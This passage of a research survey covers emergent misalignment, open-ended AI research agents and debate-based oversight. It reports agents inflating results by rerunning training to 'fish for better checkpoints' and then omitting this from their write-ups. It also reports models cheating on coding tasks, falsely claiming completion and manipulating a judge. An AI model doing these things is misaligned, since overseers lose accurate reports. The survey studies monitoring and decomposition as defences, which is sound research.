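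Golechha and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. However, they tested it on one model, using a setting that their later runs suggested would weaken emergent misalignment anyway, so there may have been little to prevent. Jose and Stastny's result is stronger evidence for inoculation prompting, but it comes from one model and one set of coding problems.

### How much the effect varies

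Emergent misalignment depends heavily on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It was generally worse in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Betley and colleagues also found that weaker models hardly show it. This pattern is not very reassuring, because developers tend to give research to their most capable models.

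*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to small details of the training examples. Differences in answer length were also most of the reason a few good examples seemed to make a misaligned model behave well again almost immediately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge, or the same judge with a different threshold, scores identical answers. The usual score also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

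In related work that Betley and colleagues summarise, models were trained on a mix of harmful and harmless examples, and emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. When training covers thousands of varied tasks, a few bad ones might therefore do little damage. But the share of bad examples does not stay fixed when a model learns by trial and reward. A cheat that is rare at first becomes more common each time it earns a reward, as it did in Jose and Stastny's runs.

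### Remedies and their limits

The remedies change either what the model learns to do or how it interprets what it has done.

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the tests so that cheating fails | Jose and Stastny's Llama models stayed less misaligned when trained this way | Developers have to find the flaws first |
| Tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable | It prevented wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study and in Jose and Stastny's | It can make the model learn to cheat faster |
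| Stop training early | *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* avoided the effect in most cases and kept over 90% of the skill | The model that Betley and colleagues tracked was still improving at its task as misalignment grew |
| Train further on harmless examples | Betley and colleagues report success even with narrow examples from another field | *An Emergent Mirage* traced much of one apparent recovery to answer length |

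Inoculation prompting is the most surprising of these, and its limits are not yet fully known. In separate experiments, Anthropic found it hard to predict which prompts would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Developers must also foresee that cheating is possible before they can write a prompt that permits it. In the April study, the researchers had not foreseen any of their agents' shortcuts.

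A model can also seem cured when it isn't. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies, a model may behave well on ordinary tests but badly when a prompt contains a certain cue. According to the summary of this result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, three remedies all reduced misalignment, but some of what remained appeared only with particular cues, some of which were harmless prompts. Testing a remedy with only the original questions would miss this.

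### Broad behaviour without a broad goal

Good behaviour can spread the same way bad behaviour does. The harmless examples in the table came from one narrow field but improved a model's answers in others. In the August study, training methods developed on a few tests of each alignment failure also helped on a held-out test of a different kind. If apparent intent is what spreads, training a model on thousands of tasks where it earns its rewards honestly might make it more honest elsewhere. This is the best reason to hope that varied training helps, but it depends on the rewards being sound, so Cotra's third step matters again.

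Emergent misalignment is also different from the learned goals that worry Cotra. Betley and colleagues describe it as "non-goal-directed", with harmful answers scattered across many subjects. A model that praises a dictator in one conversation and recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in another isn't necessarily trying to achieve anything. The trading scenario comes closer to goal-directed behavior, because framing the manager would benefit the model. But the scenario provides the motive and the opportunity and lasts for a single episode, so it can't show that the model has a goal that persists across tasks. The finding that errors become less consistent over long chains of action is also evidence against stable long-range goals in current models.

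The evidence that agents can learn wrong goals from a correct reward comes mostly from small agents in simple games, where researchers can test every alternative. Experiments on large language models provide good evidence that narrow training can change behaviour broadly, though not in every model. The link between varied tasks and learned search still rests on theory. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered an argument rather than an experiment because they expected the effect mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. None of the language-model experiments here varied the number of task types while holding the rest of training fixed, which would be the most direct test of whether variety makes aims broader.

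Until someone runs that test, there is a stronger case for using separately trained systems to keep aims narrow, as long as they really are separate. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes one way they may not be. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a reader would see nothing harmful in them. Developers who train one specialised system on the output of another could pass on a fault in this way, even if the two systems do completely different jobs.

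## What happens when the research question is left open?

The agents that worked on honesty, jailbreaks and weak teachers all had a score to raise, but most scientific questions don't come with one. An agent that spends days on such a question still has to decide which ideas to keep, whether a result is good enough and when to stop, so it needs another criterion. If people don't supply one, the agent has to choose its own, and it then specifies part of its own objective.

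### Stand-ins for a score

When the research question is left open, one possible objective is novelty. *InnoGym*, a set of 18 tasks from science and engineering, rates agents on how much their methods differ from earlier ones and, separately, on how much they improve on the best known solution. Some agents came up with novel methods, but a lack of robustness limited the resulting gains.

Novelty alone also rewards noise. A television tuned to static never shows the same picture twice, but there is soon nothing left to learn from watching it. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, deal with this by defining open-endedness through an observer. A system produces a sequence of outputs, and an observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict output number T. If E[ℓ(t, T)] is the expected error of that prediction,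 the system is open-ended for that observer when its outputs are both of these:

- **Novel.** However much the observer has seen, harder outputs are still to come. For every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnable.** Seeing more outputs makes any given later one easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Both conditions would hold if, for example, the error were T − t. After ten outputs, the observer's error would be 10 for output 20 and 20 for output 30. Watching ten more would cut the error for output 30 to 10. Television static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned how random it is, later pictures are no harder to predict than the next one. Switching the television between unrelated random channels may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the second condition because seeing earlier channels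 doesn't help the observer predict later ones.

This definition concerns what a system produces over time. A system with a narrow objective can meet it, and an agent with a very broad assignment may fail to because it produces nothing that surprises anyone. AlphaGo aims only to win at Go, but Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended during training because it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players and that those players could learn from. They add that this kind of practice can't by itself produce science that combines ideas from distant fields.

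Under this definition, the observer decides what is worth discovering by choosing which features of the outputs to predict. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a large model could stand in for the observer inside the system, because it has learned from human data what people find interesting. Such a model would probably be good at rejecting static, but it may be worse at recognising an idea whose value people have not yet seen. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, point out that the potential of deep neural networks was unclear to AI researchers for many years, and a model trained on those researchers' papers could have inherited their doubts.

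Automated reviewers and rubrics are more specific. An automated reviewer is a model that reads a finished paper as a conference referee would. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain and assigns marks to each item. An agent can consult either one many times a day, which makes them useful for revision but also gives the agent many chances to learn what earns a good review or high marks.

Human experts' verdicts on research vary a great deal, even though experts are the obvious authority. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and they disagree on 24, each has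 accepted 12 that the other rejected, which is half of its list.

*ResearchGym* (2026) avoids these stand-ins by hiding the methods of published papers and grading the agents with the papers' own evaluation scripts. Agents can invent their own methods, but only because someone has already decided what to measure.

### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues are concerned with "open-ended search", in which an algorithm keeps producing new things without a fixed target, often in imitation of evolution. They describe three levels at which its results can depart from what people want:

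1. The **ideal objective** is what the experimenter hopes to get, which normally includes doing no harm.
2. The **explicit incentives** are what the algorithm actually rewards.
3. The **agent incentives** are what the agents that emerge from the search pursue.

The levels correspond closely to an objective, a specification and a learned goal. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the ideal objective directly, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to creative results. An experimenter who hopes to evolve intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction. Small changes to those conditions can have large and unpredictable effects much later, so it is hard to know what to adjust when the results are unwelcome.

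Ecoffet and colleagues' main example of agents diverging from the incentives that produced them is biological evolution, which rewarded reproduction and produced people who use birth control. They think much of this divergence is good, because a society that cared only about reproducing would have no use for justice or most of what people value. They suggest it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow their original incentives, whereas most alignment research tries to prevent this. The example is less encouraging for developers. People approve of the divergence by human standards, but developers of an open-ended system would be in evolution's position, with no guarantee that they would like what their agents came to value.

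Ecoffet and colleagues also compare two imaginary societies that want to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and restricts what they tell each other, which probably slows progress badly. They don't claim to know how to get most of the first society's benefits with the second's safety.

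Hughes and colleagues argue that people can't steer a system whose discoveries they don't understand. Such a system would also stop being open-ended for them, because its outputs would no longer be learnable. They add that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design and often have no well-defined objective for people to correct. In a field as wide as mathematics, such a system might pursue obscure theorems, so a steerable one would also have to bring important surprises to people's attention.

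Much of this literature draws on evolution and on agents in small simulated worlds. In contrast, the learned goals of a language model with a research question come mostly from earlier training, not from its current search. The problem of steering applies to it more directly, because the agent decides over several days what to look at and what to drop, and people see only what it chose to report unless they read its logs.

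### The AI Scientist and peer review

Sakana AI's The AI Scientist was an early attempt to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. In the first version, released in 2024, people supplied a code template for a research area, and the system proposed and tested changes to it. The system chose its own idea, but the assignment was still fairly narrow because the template set the subject and provided a working experiment. AI Scientist-v2, from 2025, works without templates and searches through a branching tree of experiments.

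The developers of the second version entered three of its papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another major machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. This shows that a system without a human template can produce a paper that workshop reviewers would accept, but three attempts are too few to show how often. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Workshops also generally accept less finished work than the main conference. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, but people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

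Kirgis and colleagues object to blind review as a test because automated papers are so cheap to produce that a developer can submit many and mention only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. The AI Scientist's result is less open to this objection because the number of submissions is known. But a referee with only a few hours may still be unable to tell whether a finding is correct, new and useful.

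### Two papers that nobody had published

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew each question thoroughly, so they had the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers grade the agents' work, a method they call "shadow evaluation". Besides the question about drifting data, they asked whether a language model's "persona", or stable pattern of behaviour, can be broken down into traits that people can control by changing the model's internal numbers. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a 24-hour extension that Kirgis and colleagues granted after both agents had submitted papers that their own automated reviewers rated weak rejects.

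| Criterion | Personas | Data drift |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines without help. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The trouble started when those hypotheses failed. Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure:

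- **Judging what is good enough.** The personas agent picked five traits by hand, including "cheerful" and "verbose", and measured each mainly by counting words associated with it. It had trained the model on text typical of the same traits, so a high count could reflect borrowed vocabulary.
- **Responding to criticism.** Automated reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims, and did not redesign the experiments.
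- **Starting again.** The drift agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that what it had been looking for could not be found, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called a "proof by example" fallacy.
- **Managing time and money.** Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. One declared its project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
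- **Keeping to instructions.** Both papers ran over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Several of these failures involve decisions that the agents would not have faced if they had been given a score. They had to choose their own evidence and measures, and they chose weak ones. The word count was a proxy that the agent built itself and then relied on.

The automated reviewers gave limited help. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the authors rejected outright. It also listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One outside tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents treated this as more significant than it was. Because every paper was bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised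 a good one.

The agents were mostly honest about their weak results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they define as deceiving the reviewer with an attractive but unsupported claim. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and then drop them. Five times, a subagent (a helper given work by the main agent) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. Some collaborators thought that settling so early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

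The researchers repeated the drift experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, to check whether the first agent's model or software was at fault. They also added an outer loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The new agent found a dataset with real drift, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left to write the paper. Otherwise, it repeated nearly all of the first agent's failures.

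Two questions are a small sample, and both came from papers aimed at a top conference, so easier research might have gone better. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they warn that this could have affected the design or the interpretation. These biases make the exact scores less reliable but seem unlikely to explain the rejections, because a possibly circular measure and a general claim drawn from a few failed attempts would be faults in any paper. The original authors had also spent months on their work and used far more computing, though an agent that leaves half its budget unspent might not have used more.

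### Rediscovering a known method

An agent can choose its own ideas and still receive a score. InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, asks agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they haven't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

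GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. The method also seems to have come from existing methods the model had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made both results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Their records show that both understood this would inflate the result. Fable 5 said the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and hardly acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

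GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved differently on the drift question, where it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. One possible reason is that InnovationEval gave it a score, which it could raise by repeating training runs. This explanation is tentative because there was only one run of each kind, and the two used different software and instructions. It would be consistent with the cheating in the scored tasks, where agents also re-ran methods until they got a lucky result.

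Newer models took the same test after SDPO had probably entered their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not mention in its report. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original. Fable 5 didn't either, even when given the text of the paper, so the agents lacked more than the idea. This is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents can do the engineering, because keeping experiments running is different from working out why a promising method isn't helping yet.

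The comparison favors the human researchers because SDPO is a published success, and the test leaves out human projects that spent as much and found nothing. The 15% share therefore doesn't measure how an agent compares with a typical research team, and a different paper might give a different figure.

Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research, which removes much of the benefit of using one. Another model could do some of the checking. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta. Their benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 records of research agents at work. The typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands. Only one command is a cheat, and the monitoring model has to identify it. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheats found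 with the share of accusations that are correct. A model inserted the cheats in 128 of the records, so agents' own cheating may be easier or harder to spot. Every record contains a cheat, so the test doesn't show how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

### A sentence or a detailed brief

Li and colleagues also varied how much direction people gave to an agent with an open task. In AutoBenchmark, a research agent creates a benchmark for other research agents. It decides what to measure, then writes ten tasks with evidence, grading criteria and reference solutions. Other models attempt the tasks, and the agent revises the benchmark over ten rounds to make it harder.

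Difficulty alone is a poor proxy, because broken or impossible tasks also get low scores. Li and colleagues therefore had automated judges check each version for validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality, and the agent could build only on versions that passed all five checks. The agent's reference solution also had to score at least 0.9 under its own grading. The judges caught faults that the scores could not reveal. In one version, supposedly neutral files gave away the answers. In another, the agent cited a book chapter but had saved only a university home page.

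The clearest results come from Rebuttal Bench, which tests whether a model can tell if a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The table gives four models' scores on the tasks, and lower scores indicate harder tasks.

| Direction from people | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose its own subject | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
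| One sentence of intent | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed brief and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

A single sentence of direction made little difference for three of the four models, but the detailed brief made the benchmark much harder for all of them. It became harder even for Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the revisions, so the agent had done more than find weaknesses in the two models it was working against. Without direction, the agent's benchmarks also failed the quality checks more often and did not pass all five until the fourth round. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, the detailed brief lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

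The comparison has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues made only one run without direction, and its benchmark was on a different subject from the others. The detailed brief always came with a selection of sources, so either the brief or the sources could have produced the gain. Meta's Muse Spark wrote the benchmarks, attempted them and judged their quality, so it may have accepted its own mistakes.

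A third benchmark, about repairing code that trains a model badly without crashing, allowed a more controlled test. After five rounds the agent had stalled, and Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two ways, with the same agent, aim and sources. In one, a person told the agent to set a job lasting several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by testing how the code behaves. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in the continuation without help, and Nemotron's fell to 48.8, compared with 83.8. This is a single run, but a difference in sources can't explain the result.

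Detailed direction had the opposite effect in the April study of weak teachers, where agents did worse when they had to follow a prescribed sequence of steps. The difference is probably that those agents already had a score that measured success, so the steps only restricted their search for a method. The agent in AutoBenchmark had a measure of difficulty and some general checks, but no good account of what makes a benchmark worth having, which the detailed brief partly supplied.

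### Ability, instructions or aims?

Some of these failures seem to reflect a lack of ability. The agents broke a clear page limit and used their budgets poorly, even though they could check them at any time. *InnovatorBench* found impatience and poor resource management in 2025 models working on scored research tasks, so these problems can occur without an open question. Adding instructions didn't necessarily help. After agents explored too little in trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues barred them from starting to write for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

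Limits of this kind may not last. Kirgis and colleagues mention a complex board game that models such as Claude Opus 4.8 played no better after 30 attempts, even when they could keep notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improve substantially over ten games. The earlier agents seemed to lack this sort of ability, although learning from a lost game is different from recognising that a research project has failed.

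Other failures stem more from the assignment. The shadow evaluations required a paper and did not let an agent report that it had no answer, which Kirgis and colleagues accept may have encouraged the negative-results paper. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, said it missed the point of his own team's paper, which was partly to create a space of traits that people could search when training future personas. The agent's instructions had not stated that purpose. Africa said he would leave the remark out of a formal review, but it shows how easily an expert's aim can be missing from the written question.

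Repeating the drift experiment with a second model doesn't separate the two explanations, because both models received nearly the same instructions. The divided run in AutoBenchmark separates them better, because only the instructions changed. The agent could build a much harder benchmark once someone told it how, so it had the practical skill but had not worked out for itself what the benchmark needed. Whether that counts as a failure of ability or of specification depends on who was supposed to write the specification. Leaving the question open gives that job to the agent, so doing it well becomes one of the abilities the task requires.

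The inflated results in InnovationEval fit either explanation less well, because the agents understood what their reruns would do. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Clearer rules might prevent some of it. When Li and colleagues were preparing HackBench, their agents rarely cheated if the instructions explicitly forbade it. Greater ability alone might not help, since an agent that is better at research could also be better at choosing evidence that makes a weak result look convincing. The experts who reviewed the two shadow papers could see that the evidence was poor, but they would find the problem harder to spot if an agent chose its measures skilfully for the wrong purpose.

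## Can a large research aim be split into checkable tasks and put back together?

The experts who rejected the two shadow papers had already spent months on the same questions. Most people who receive an agent's work will know less than those experts did, and on some questions nobody will know enough to judge the whole result. One way around this is decomposition, in which people split the work into pieces small enough to judge, judge each one and combine the verdicts. If it works, they can keep agents to bounded, checkable tasks and still pursue a large aim. But the pieces must cover the aim, and combining the results can introduce an error even if every piece is sound.

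### Splitting the work or splitting the evaluation

Researchers developed the main methods as ways to train AI on work that people cannot evaluate unaided. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call theirs iterated amplification. Their example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Few people could say at a glance which is better, and finding out by building one would take about ten years. A person can ask smaller questions instead, such as which design costs more, and split those again into construction, maintenance and disruption. Training repeats the following steps:

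1. A person receives a question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into one.
4. The AI learns to give the combined answer directly.
5. The improved AI answers the next set of subquestions, so the person can deal with slightly harder questions.

At first the AI answers at random and the person does all the work. If everything goes well, the AI eventually gives roughly the answers that an enormous team of copies of that person would reach. The standard for a good transit system is implicit in how the person divides the question and weighs the answers, so nobody writes a scoring rule for it.

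Christiano and colleagues tested the training on five toy problems. In one, the AI was given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after dozens of shuffles. Forty shuffles are the same as twenty followed by another twenty, so the question can be split in two. The AI learned all five tasks almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment shows that the training can work when a good decomposition exists and gives no evidence that people can find one for a transit system.

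*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which splits up the evaluation of a task rather than the task itself. For example, when one agent writes a research paper, people judge it with help from another agent, which checks whether the experiments were sound, whether the text reports them accurately and whether the finding is new. People train the helper first, on these narrower jobs, and can later use the stronger, paper-writing agent to help judge something harder. The method relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. The paper gives peer review as an example, but the disagreements between the NeurIPS committees suggest that peer review is weak support for this assumption.

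The list of aspects to evaluate also has to be complete, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. And mistakes must not grow from one level to the next. Suppose each answer depends on two answers from the level below, and the lowest-level answers are each right 99% of the time, independently. An answer six levels up depends on 64 of them, and all 64 are right only about 53% of the time. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether errors accumulate like this or whether training can dampen them, for instance by having some agents look for others' mistakes.

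*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems split up a task as they argue. They take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The paper's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so honesty becomes the best way to win.

Their example of counting primes shows how little the judge may need to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice divides it again, and after at most 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The full argument covers a million numbers, but the judge follows one path through it and checks only whether the number at the end is prime. This works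 because Bob always knows which half contains the error.

### Judging one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each sees only one step. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Other participants, who never saw the review, each estimated how likely a single step was to hold, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

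Without an argument to read, participants guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from 91% to 60%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on whose estimates counted.

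Judges were especially bad at noticing that something was missing. One claim stated that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Judges accepted this, but the reviewer was pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't expose the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and missing evidence can't be quoted. A research report can mislead in the same way if its results are all correct but it omits the control experiment that would explain them away.

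Ought expected that larger arguments and better instructions would help, but had not yet tried them. Its two-level arguments had about four steps each, far fewer than most research conclusions need.

### A false conclusion with no visible mistake

Larger arguments bring a different problem. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe debates about physics problems in which people played both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant, so the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater who had not seen the later discussion. A teammate played the copy, since the debaters were human. But the researchers found no remedy for one trick, which they call the obfuscated argument.

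The simplest version comes from logic. Suppose a debater wants to prove F, which is false. The debater picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: "A", and "if A, then F". Exactly one of them is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Nobody in the debate knows which, because nobody knows whether A is true. The debater then defends each claim with two more in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and a judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

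The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to say where the argument fails. Insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, people could build arguments like this for every physics problem they were studying. Iterated amplification has an equivalent weakness, because a tree of subquestions can include some that the AI cannot answer and still look sound. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not overturn it. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

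*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability that she thinks is too high or too low. If she has hidden a mistake so well that she can't find it either, she can't reliably show that any of Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and on average she loses.

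The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps to hold and each has a probability of 99.99%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. If each step has a probability of 99.9%, that falls to 37%. No human judge can tell 99.99% confidence from 99.9%, so the argument proves very little in practice even if it is valid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win only for honest arguments that are stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Their protection against dishonest arguments doesn't need this condition. A research programme could try to meet the stability condition by supporting each important conclusion in several independent ways.

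These guarantees assume that debaters play well, which trained models don't always do. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, built the first full version of this protocol with trained language models and report misaligned incentives, even though they designed the rewards to match the theory. Results for simpler debates are more encouraging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe work at Google DeepMind in which one model solved mathematics problems and another judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the solver was trained on the judge's verdict alone, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy levelled off at a higher point. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy with the true answers.

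The critic also learned to manipulate the judge by writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In early runs, accuracy collapsed until the researchers limited the length of the critic's responses, which may also have cut some valid objections. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) finds that debate beats one-sided advice only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. All of this work used problems with known answers, because the researchers could not have measured accuracy otherwise.

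### Misleading results without deception

Obfuscated arguments come from a debater trying to win, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that research agents could convince people a dangerous system is safe even without intending to deceive anyone.

In one proposed scenario, a company uses each generation of agents to help align the next. Its research should produce an "overall safety assessment", a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing an aim of its own). In the early stages, agents write code and run experiments while people choose the research targets and put the assessment together. Later, agents do more of the choosing and assembling, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of its grants.

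Some parts of this assessment are still hard to judge after it is split up. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful agent by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models deliberately made misaligned. One subtask is then to decide how much they can infer from those experiments about a stronger model, which is also hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

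Review also raises the share of remaining mistakes that are subtle. Suppose a set of reports contains 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. The first review finds 50 mistakes. Of the 50 that remain, 45 are subtle, so a second review by people with the same catch rates finds only nine. The reports now look nearly free of mistakes, but 41 remain. Review has the same effect on human research, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that it is stronger for agents, because developers train them on human approval and so reward work in which reviewers find nothing wrong.

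Some mistakes may also be unlike any that reviewers are used to. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would probably not do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

There is much better evidence that agents make mistakes than that people miss them. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such work in 29% of samples. People detected all of these cases, so the figures are little help in estimating how many others went unnoticed. One experiment they propose could provide an estimate. One team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would use an agent to try to find them.

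Their second concern is about combining results that are each correct. Every result carries some uncertainty, and the uncertainties are correlated if the results come from the same model, method or assumption. They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how language models acquire a character, and that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

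### Ten passes and one shared flaw

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that a safe model passes each of ten tests with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Before the tests, the model is equally likely to be either. Each pass is three times as likely from a safe model, so if the tests are independent, ten passes multiply the odds in favour of safety by

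3¹⁰ = 59,049

The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw, which lets either kind of model pass each of them with probability 0.9. The model might have learned to recognise tests of this type, for example. The odds that it is unsafe after ten passes are

[0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰] / 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

or 1 to 10, which is a chance of about 1 in 11. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, where the tests are flawed and the model passes them just as a safe one would. The table shows the chance that the model is unsafe after different numbers of passes.

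| Tests passed | Independent tests | 1% chance of a shared flaw | 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3.9 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 3 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 8.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 244 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 10.6 |
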